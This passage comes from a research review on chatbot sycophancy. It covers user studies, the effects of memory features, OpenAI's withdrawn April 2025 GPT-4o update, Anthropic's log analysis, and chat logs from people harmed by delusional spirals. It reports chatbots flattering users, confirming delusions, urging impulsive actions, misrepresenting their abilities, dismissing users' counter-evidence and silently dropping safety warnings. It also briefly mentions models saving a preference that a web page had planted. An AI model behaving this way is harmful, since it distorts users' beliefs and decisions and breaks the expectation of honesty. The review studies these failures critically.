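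Shorter companion experiments help explain this. In one, 391 people rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for emotional support and making them feel good about themselves, but not for information. In another, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need a little more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

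In a further experiment on quarrels, with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. Some of the large effect that Cheng and colleagues found earlier may therefore have come from their comparison chatbot, which criticised the user.

### Describing a style without objecting to it

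After three weeks, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them. The researchers used these ratings to check whether each version had come across as intended, and concluded that it had. People could therefore describe their chatbot's general style after 12 sessions.

These ratings don't show that participants noticed sycophancy, because the questions asked how much validation they had received, not how much they had deserved. For example, a woman who thinks she was right to end a friendship could give her chatbot the highest score for validation and mean it as praise. Each participant also used only one version of the chatbot, so none of them could compare its answers with another version's answers to the same problem.

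The other ratings suggest that people didn't treat the validation as a fault. The sycophantic group found its conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and was more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. They also felt better understood at the end than at the beginning. If they had learned to see through the agreement, they might have turned against the chatbot by the later sessions.

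In the team's choice study, which made comparison easier, 500 people discussed one personal situation with all three versions, labelled only A, B and C, for three turns each. They then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

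Most people therefore preferred the sycophantic version even after seeing how other versions handled the same problem, a comparison the students in the debugging study couldn't make. The reasons people gave for this preference suggest that they weren't simply mistaking agreement for better advice. But the researchers didn't ask which version would have supported anyone who wrote to it, so some people may have recognised the sycophancy and liked it, while others missed it. Three turns were also too few to show whether any version would become more agreeable over a longer conversation.

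### People who saw a chatbot change its position

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether users notice drift, although its aim was to study how people and chatbots influence each other. Participants spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o on a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The researchers told the chatbot to argue against each person's opinion. One group used a standard version, and another used a version that had personal information about them.

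The participants barely changed their minds, but GPT-4o's position moved toward theirs. In the standard group, the average gap between the two positions shrank from 3.5 to 1.7 points on a 5-point scale. On average, GPT-4o ended up closer to neutral but did not take the user's side. It was less likely to shift in later turns than in early ones.

Afterwards, people rated how similar the chatbot's position had been to theirs at the beginning and at the end. In the standard group, they reported that the gap had closed by about 2.3 points on a 9-point scale. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people perceived much less change than had occurred. The two changes were measured on different scales, but the conclusion still holds when each is expressed as a share of its scale's range: 29% for the perceived change and 44% for the measured one. A bigger problem is that the measured change came from asking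 GPT-4o to state its opinion again after the debate. Participants never saw that answer, so they may have judged the visible replies correctly.

Participants also rated how "sycophantic (overly agreeable)" the chatbot had been. The averages were 4.6 for the standard version and 4.4 for the personalised one, both just below the midpoint of 5. Many people saw the chatbot come closer to their view without finding it especially sycophantic. After arguing for ten minutes, they may reasonably have thought they had persuaded it. The experiment can't show whether people distinguished undue agreement from a fair concession, because no group debated a chatbot that held its position or conceded only to good arguments.

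A longer study suggests that users can also mistake a chatbot's programmed behaviour for a response to their feedback. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day for a month. Without telling them, the researchers switched Day between two strategies, pursuing one subject in depth and moving between subjects. Sixteen people described Day as adjusting to their feedback. When the researchers revealed the strategies, 11 reconsidered such moments. One had believed that Day had learned not to dig deeper, but the strategy in use at the time never did so. The study didn't examine agreement, but users whose chatbot grows more agreeable could similarly conclude that it has come to understand them.

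### The missing test of drift

No published experiment appears to have made a chatbot gradually more agreeable and then asked users whether they noticed. Tests with a constantly sycophantic chatbot can't show whether users would notice, because users in those tests only have to recognise that the chatbot is agreeable, not that it has become more so.

Users might notice growing agreement more easily than a constant level of agreement, because they can compare the chatbot's replies with its franker early ones. They might also notice it less easily, because each step is small and they may have forgotten the early replies. In Rehani and colleagues' study, readers rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. If a chatbot moved between those extremes in 20 equal steps, neighbouring replies would differ by about 0.12 standard deviations.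 A user would see more of the full difference if she compared the latest reply with ones further back.

People who compare two chatbots also know when to look for a difference, because they switch from one to the other. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* finished with one chatbot before starting with the other, and most still missed the sycophancy. When a chatbot gradually becomes more agreeable within a conversation, there is no such switch. A single rating at the end would not show much about whether the user noticed the change, since a middling score could mean that she noticed a frank beginning and a flattering end, or that she noticed nothing.

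A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that drifts toward agreement or one that stays equally frank, then ask both groups whether its readiness to agree had changed. The difference between their answers would give a d′, a measure of how well people detect the drift. A third group should use an honest chatbot that becomes more positive because the user's plan really improves. Without this group, people who call every friendlier reply sycophantic would seem good at detecting drift. A fourth group could use a chatbot that starts out flattering and becomes franker. If people noticed that change much more often, poor memory alone couldn't explain why they missed the drift toward agreement.

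## Studies of memory features

The chatbot in the three-week experiment kept no information between sessions, but many products now have a memory feature that carries information about a user into later conversations. This lets a chatbot tailor its replies to the user from the first message of a new conversation. Several studies have measured how stored information changes a model's replies, but fewer have examined how it changes users' opinions of those replies.

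### How a memory feature works

A chatbot that "remembers" someone is still running the same model. The product has added text about her to the context. Suppose the café owner mentions in April that she is planning a café and that long lists of warnings stress her out. A typical memory feature then works in four steps:

1. The chatbot, or a separate program, picks out details that may be useful later and writes them down, for example "is opening a café" and "finds warnings stressful".
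2. The product stores these notes as a list or merges them into a memory profile. It may also keep the old conversations so that it can search them.
3. When she starts a new conversation in June, the product adds the profile to the context, searches for old passages that resemble her message, or does both.
4. The model writes its reply from all of this text. She normally sees only her own message and the reply.

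ChatGPT has separate settings for saved memories and past conversations. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, users can turn on saved memories alone, both, or neither. Anthropic gave all Claude users a memory feature in March 2026. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* explains that after each chat, Claude extracts details such as the user's role and preferences and adds them to a running summary. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how users can also ask Claude to search their earlier conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can draw on a person's web search history.

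Users can see and delete much of what these products store. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) says that users can view, edit or delete Claude's memory topic by topic, and that Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs unless users turn this on. Claude creates memories by default, but users can pause or reset the feature, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Removing something from ChatGPT can take more work, because deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users to remove the information from every place it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Users can avoid memory altogether by opening a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

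A user who reads her whole profile still can't tell which parts affected a particular reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots should show this.

In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison reported that ChatGPT's memory of past chats omitted the chatbot's own replies. If so, the café owner's hopes would carry over into her next conversation, but the chatbot's warning about the rent would not. Companies change these systems often, so ChatGPT may no longer work this way.

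### What ChatGPT recorded about real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the saved memories of ChatGPT users. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Eighty regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, did this and donated their records. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

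ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without being asked, though the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 35% of participants had health information in theirs. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

About 52% of the memories described a user's mind, a broad category that includes plans and preferences as well as emotions. One memory recorded that a user feared failure, particularly when making major career decisions. All these shares are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the memories, and its labels for personal data matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time.

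The researchers found that 84% of the memories had a direct basis in what the user had said. The other 16% may include mistakes or inferences the user never stated. Even an accurate memory can affect a chatbot's honesty. A chatbot that has a note about a user's fear of failure could use it to explain a risk more carefully, or could understate the risk to avoid upsetting them.

### Advice with and without a user's history

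Jain and colleagues tested whether real users' histories make models more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges replaced their usual chatbot with one running on GPT-4.1 Mini. They sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics including coursework, recipes, travel and money. The average conversation was about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 25,000 words.

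The researchers then took ten posts about quarrels from an internet forum. Readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student could plausibly have asked about them, and gave them to five models. Each model answered with no earlier context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile created from that history. The researchers also tested conversations of the same length, unrelated to any of the students, as context.

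GPT-4o judged the replies. It counted a reply as sycophantic only if the reply didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the user's conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
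| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The increases with memory profiles are striking because a student's coursework and recipes are almost irrelevant to who was at fault in a quarrel. An honest chatbot might use the profile to choose a better example or a gentler tone, but it would have little reason to change its verdict.

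The profile may not be the only cause, however. The researchers told the model to personalise its reply when they gave it the profile, but not when they gave it the full conversations. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Commercial products may use different instructions, but the researchers couldn't test these because companies don't offer their memory features to outside programs.

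Some of the effect of the conversations had nothing to do with the user. The unrelated conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama's results are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and 55% of the unrelated conversations, and the researchers had to exclude those cases. They think Llama may have shown no increase with memory profiles because it wrote them poorly.

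GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of user context. But even without context, it failed to find any fault with the user in 41% of its replies.

### Agreeing with a user and adopting her perspective

The tests using quarrels measured what Jain and colleagues call agreement sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters or affirms the user too much. They distinguish this from perspective sycophancy, in which a chatbot mirrors the user's point of view too closely. It can do that without agreeing with anything the user has said. For example, if asked to explain one healthcare policy, it might choose a public insurance scheme for a left-wing user and tax-free savings accounts for a right-wing one. Both explanations could be accurate, and neither user would see what the other received.

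The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain a policy on each of ten political topics, once with a student's conversations in the context and once without. The students saw the two explanations side by side and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own views. They also rated how well the model had guessed their politics.

Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had worked out the student's politics. When the guess was very accurate, explanations reflected the student's views more closely than when the model made no guess, by a quarter to half a point. Agreement can therefore rise with almost any context in some models, but a model needs information about someone's politics to mirror them. Whether such mirroring is excessive is partly a matter of opinion, since a user may reasonably want an explanation in terms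 she cares about.

Students rated the two explanations differently in 48% of the pairs. Context may not account for all of these differences, because a model can choose a different policy each time it answers. The students never rated two explanations that both came without context, so it is unknown how often they would have rated those differently too. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that users can see the effect of context when they have a comparison.

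### Profiles, conversations and the length of the context

Jain and colleagues' results leave open whether a model responds to the particular user or just to extra text. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular user when it shouldn't. A message might combine a false claim with flattery or an emotional appeal. Fourteen models answered each message after different kinds of context, and another model judged whether they had failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

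| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation containing personal material, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation, with no profile | −1.45 |
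| A different person's profile | Little change |

The comparison with a different person's profile shows that the models responded to information that fitted the user, not merely to the presence of a profile. Length alone didn't make them more agreeable either. This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that unrelated conversations raised agreement in three models. The difference may come from the material. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding, while Jain and colleagues used general factual and writing tasks. The models and tests also differed.

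Every model agreed inappropriately more often when given the user's own profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was about the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims. The researchers designed every message to invite agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often memory misleads real users.

The effect was strongest when the profile came immediately before the user's message and weaker when a long conversation separated them. If products behave the same way, memory could influence the first reply in a new conversation more than later ones. A user who treats that first reply as the chatbot's unbiased opinion would then be relying on the reply her profile had affected most.

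In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems that search stored information, as many products do. They built 1,700 questions from the long dialogue histories of 20 people, then tested several models without memory and with each of four memory systems developed for research or for use by programmers. Some questions contained a factual mistake related to the person's interests. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 on these questions without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. When users described a moral or social dilemma, models with memory were also more likely to take their side.

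Part of the problem was that the systems retrieved stored information even when it was irrelevant to the question. The models then gave this material more than twice as much weight as the question, according to measurements of their internal attention. The tested models are fairly old, and the questions were written to expose misuse of memory. However, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar problems across 13 models. User profiles and retrieved memories consistently worsened several biases, including excessive agreement.

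### An adviser or a debating partner

Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a model more accommodating. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl gave nine models the same questions with and without an invented description of the user, including details such as age, job and personality. Another model compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, that model should pick each kind of reply half the time.

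On requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was judged more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 27% of the time. Given a description of the user, the models sympathised more but also questioned the user's assumptions more. When the models judged who was at fault in a quarrel, personalisation again made them gentler but had no consistent effect on whom they blamed.

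In a debate, where the chatbot had already taken a position, the judging model rated the personalised reply as more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time. Kelley and Riedl think a description of the user reinforces the model's role, so a model acting as an adviser looks for a better diagnosis, while one acting as a debating partner looks for common ground.

The results on advice need some caution because the researchers attached the descriptions to the questions at random. If someone asks how to deal with a boss who ignores her, and the description says she is disorganised, a model may suggest that her disorganisation is the real problem. That answer challenges her framing, but it is more honest only if the evidence supports it.

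Kelley and Riedl's results for the quarrels differed from those of Jain and colleagues, who found that memory profiles made three models much less willing to find fault with the user. The results possibly differed because Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models to use the descriptions. If so, a company could keep the memory feature and reduce the problem by changing how it tells a model to use memory.

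### What a stored preference leaves out

Memory can also make a chatbot less forthcoming without making it say anything false. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each decision had two or three points that the user needed to know. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to set up a generator out of the rain, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

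The models omitted at least one critical point in 4–16% of their answers when their memory contained only the facts of the situation. Cahyono then added one line saying that the user preferred short, simple answers. The share rose to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 27% for GLM-5.3 Flash and 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The share was lower for GPT-6 Luna (12%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (14%), up from 4% for both. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

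A user who asks for short answers may not expect that request to remove a safety warning from an answer months later. The omission was avoidable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite included the warning about distance in a 23-word answer in the generator scenario.

The preference can also come from the model's own notes. After a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers in a chat, the models recorded this as a general trait in 78–100% of cases. Four of the five then left out critical points somewhat more often on unrelated topics, although for most of them the earlier chat itself may have caused much of the increase. Some models also saved a preference that a web page had planted, which the user had never expressed.

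Cahyono tried two remedies. An instruction to admit when details were missing reduced silent omissions to 2–8% of answers, but did not restore most of the missing information. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile restored more of them in four of the five models. The instruction is still useful for honesty, because a user who knows something is missing can ask for it.

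### Whether memory makes users trust a chatbot more

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that measured how people respond, whereas the experiments above measured what models write. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third group's received no information about them.

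People rated both informed chatbots as clearly more personalised than the uninformed one (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the questionnaire), but they didn't feel closer to them or find them more competent. All three groups felt closer to their chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful as the days went by, so these increases came from repeated use rather than from memory.

A few results did differ between the groups. At the end, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. The memory group accepted somewhat more plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation (d = 0.17), but no more impossible ones. The number of personal details that people revealed also rose faster in the memory group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. Both findings were exploratory and need confirmation. If the second is confirmed,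 memory would encourage people to reveal more of the information it stores.

*Personalized to Persuade* tested whether tailored explanations make people trust and follow a chatbot more. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were too cautious. For half the participants, it explained its arguments by referring to their job, studies or hobbies, so a gardener might read about flood risk in terms of drainage. Half of each group got a warm version with praise and emojis.

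Tailoring had no detectable effect on trust or on people's decisions. Among those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54–60% in each group changed their minds. Tailoring in a neutral tone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, measured on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Adding warmth removed that disadvantage but did not make the tailored assistant more persuasive than the plain version.

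Participants had given their background on a form minutes earlier, and the assistant announced that it was using this information. A memory feature may work less openly. The assistant also didn't know participants' opinions, which may matter more than their jobs. In *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with different personalities and opinions, and trusted an assistant more when it shared their views. Memory could therefore increase trust mainly by giving a chatbot users' opinions to agree with, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence from memory to agreement to trust.

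No published experiment appears to have switched a memory feature on and off and asked users how honest the chatbot seemed, but some studies come close. *Not Forgotten* (2026) showed 43 people videos of a robot with and without memory, but asked how sociable and how disturbing it seemed, and described the effect of memory on trustworthiness as an open question. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, people whose chatbot remembered data from a wearable ring were less likely to doubt that it understood them. At least one of them also caught the chatbot wrongly saying he had slept badly when the ring had given his sleep a high score. He could check that claim against the ring's data, but users can't check most of what a chatbot says about them.

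### Familiarity and the loss of a fresh opinion

The evidence shows that stored information can change what models write, often toward more agreement. Two further worries about users are plausible but untested.

Users may mistake a chatbot's familiarity with them for candour. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), one participant felt heard "because the chatbot has access to a backstory", and another said that memory made it seem more authentic. Old friends are often frank with each other because they can risk calling a plan foolish, but a chatbot can remember a plan without being any more likely to criticise it. Neither participant said that the chatbot seemed more truthful, however, and the Google DeepMind trial gives some reason to doubt that memory has this effect, because five days of it didn't make the chatbot seem more competent.

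To test this properly, researchers would need to compare a frank chatbot with a sycophantic one, each with and without memory. If memory made both seem more honest by the same amount, users would be responding to familiarity, but if it helped users tell the two apart, it would be improving their judgement.

The other worry is that a new conversation no longer gives an independent opinion. If the café owner described her plan again in a new chat without memory, the model would have only what she wrote there. With memory, it may also receive notes that she has wanted a café for years and has already given notice at her job. Five approvals in five conversations would tell her even less than before, because each reply would depend partly on the same notes. She may not recognise their influence, especially since people often forget which ideas were their own. It is unknown how many users rely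 on new conversations for a second opinion, or realise that memory affects those conversations.

### Memory as a check on the user

Memory could also make a chatbot more honest. If the café owner said in April that she could afford £2,000 a month in rent and in June called £2,800 comfortable, a chatbot with a record of both statements could ask what had changed. A chatbot without memory would have to accept the new figure. In *MEM-STRESS*, a participant whose chatbot lacked long-term memory wanted it to use past conversations to find patterns in their stress.

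No published study appears to have tested directly whether memory makes a chatbot more likely to point out when users contradict themselves. The closest support comes from Kelley and Riedl's results on personal advice, where models questioned users' assumptions more when they were given a description of the user's traits. However, those models had no record of what the user had said before.

In a related test in *OP-Bench*, Hu and colleagues asked questions that contained plausible but false versions of the user's past, to see whether the model would go along with them. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these fell from 68 out of 100 without memory to 22–27 with it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model without memory can truthfully answer that it has no record. Still, poor recall doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores. With the MEMOS memory system, the same model answered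 78% of ordinary questions about past conversations correctly, but scored only 23 when the user misremembered them.

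## Evidence from deployed chatbots: a withdrawn update, conversation logs and one long case

Most of the evidence so far comes from chatbots that researchers set up for a study. Evidence from ordinary use is messier, but it covers far more people and much longer conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it a few days later, which was close to an accidental experiment.

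### The April 2025 update

OpenAI first published a short apology, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and started monitoring early use |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
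| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second |

OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

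Before the release, OpenAI had no test designed to catch sycophancy. The update did well on its other automated tests, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers reacted much like the students who debugged programs with two chatbots. They sensed a difference but didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about the tone and style. They knew OpenAI's rules for how the model should behave, so they were far better able to recognise the problem than an ordinary user.

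One reason people liked the chatbot in a trial but objected to it days later may be that OpenAI was looking at averages. If 2% of users hated the flattery and the rest mildly enjoyed it, the average rating would still go up. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and 2% of them is 10 million people. Users may also tire of flattery. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and someone who gives a compliment a thumbs-up may find the flattery irritating two days later.

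OpenAI made its first correction about three days after the release began, partly in response to user feedback. By 30 April, the software developer Willison had called the model's personality a big story and heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't draw attention to it, so the first people to complain noticed the change unprompted. Later complainers may have been reacting to the earlier complaints. Nobody counted the users who saw nothing unusual, or those who would have complained of flattery after any update. The episode therefore shows that some people noticed, but it can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

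### Why this was the easiest case

Sycophancy is usually harder to notice than it was that weekend. The change took two days, so people could compare the new replies with ones they had read earlier in the week. Users also posted examples on forums, where a man whose chatbot had called his business plan brilliant could find out that it had said the same about a stranger's terrible plan.

The café owner whose chatbot gradually softens its view of the rent has none of these advantages, because the change has no release date and nobody else has read the conversation. Even if she notices and complains, her complaint is unlikely to have much effect. When thousands of chatbots drift at different times, the complaints will look unrelated, whereas thousands of people objecting to the same update on the same weekend make news. The April episode is therefore weak evidence of how often people notice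 slow change.

The withdrawn update also provides little evidence about constant sycophancy, because the rollback returned users to a level of agreement they were used to. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Researchers who later used ordinary GPT-4o in experiments found that it still tended to agree with people.

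### A week of conversations with Claude

A company can also look for sycophancy in its own conversation logs, without relying on complaints. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's values with Claude's judgments, or lead the user to act against those values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

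To protect privacy, Claude models did the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.
3. Opus 4.5 then described what had happened in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study patterns without seeing anyone's messages.

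The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, the mild level includes ordinary sycophancy, such as leaving a small factual error uncorrected, and the severe level includes confirming a delusion. One in 60 is much lower than the 72% of replies that validated the user in *ELEPHANT*, but that test consisted of requests for advice, whereas about 40% of these conversations concerned software. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

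These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every rating except "severe". Opus 4.5 is also a Claude model judging Claude's replies, so it may have missed the kind of flattery it tends to produce.

When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so through sycophantic validation and rarely by inventing things. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built a larger claim on the answer. Users rarely tested the claims. In most of these conversations the distortion grew over time, which resembles a drift toward agreement. But the researchers rated each conversation as a whole, so the distortion may have grown because users made bolder claims, not because Claude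 became more willing to agree.

### What users thought of those conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Users therefore didn't treat the distortion as a fault, but we can't tell from the ratings whether they missed it or liked it.

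Ratings were lower than average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. For instance, some had sent a relative or romantic interest a message that Claude drafted, then said that it didn't sound like them. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people see these exchanges in the moment and how they feel afterwards, but the study didn't ask anyone to rate the same conversation twice. The low ratings come from other conversations, which the researchers often identified by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just blamed Claude for a mistake is unlikely to rate it highly.

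By contrast, people who had taken on a false belief gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, even when they appeared to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Sharma and colleagues infer that people's beliefs can become distorted without their realising it. These ratings are the closest the Claude data comes to measuring whether users notice this, but a thumbs-up records satisfaction with a conversation, not a judgment about Claude's honesty. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

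OpenAI had blamed user ratings for part of its April problem, which raises the question of whether Anthropic's training rewards the same behaviour. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, kept the 360 most likely to do so, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to select the best ones. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones would have been. Unlike users, who appear to like such replies, the preference model didn't score them higher, but it did little to discourage them.

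The rated conversations may also contain a slow change that individual users would struggle to notice. A comparison of conversations from many users over a year found that moderate and severe potential became more common, with a marked rise around June 2025. This rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued for months, and the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the choice of conversations to rate had changed. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which would suggest that the models were not the cause.

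### Logs from people who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot, according to the users themselves or their families. The group was much smaller than the one Sharma and colleagues studied, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues could read individual conversations and follow a person from one to the next, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't. Some participants answered a public survey and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. Where the model was known, 81% of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o.

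The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did in them. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code, using the three preceding messages as context. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of 560 test messages. Its accuracy varied widely between codes, as the last column of the table shows.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Gemini's positive labels that humans confirmed |
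|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Called the user or the ideas hugely significant | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Misrepresented its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The test samples are tiny, but they suggest that some of these shares are far too high. Moore and colleagues say in one passage that more than 80% of chatbot messages show at least one sign of sycophancy, and in another that more than 70% do. Both figures include messages that only restate what the user said, which a good listener also does.

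A more serious limitation is that the study has no comparison group. All 19 people had come to harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The *ELEPHANT* results suggest that chatbots may affirm users who never come to harm almost as often. The logs therefore can't show whether more flattery leads to more harm, or how common such harm is.

None of the 28 codes recorded whether a user suspected the chatbot of dishonesty, so the logs don't show how often users did. Some users clearly had doubts. One, after getting conflicting answers about what the chatbot could access, wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." Another challenged the chatbot's claims about AI sentience with articles and accounts from people they knew, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence. A third kept talking to the chatbot despite their doubts, reasoning that if it had lied, perhaps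 it hadn't known it was lying, and that a true friend wouldn't leave after one fight.

### Who kept the delusions going

Many of the same researchers then asked whether the users or the chatbots were sustaining the false beliefs. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues built a statistical model in which each message endorsing a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so. The effect starts at a strength β, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and halves every h turns:

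effect after t turns = β × ½^(t/h)

| Whose message influences whose | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns (h) | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot's | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's on the user's | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's on the user's own | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's on the chatbot's own | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

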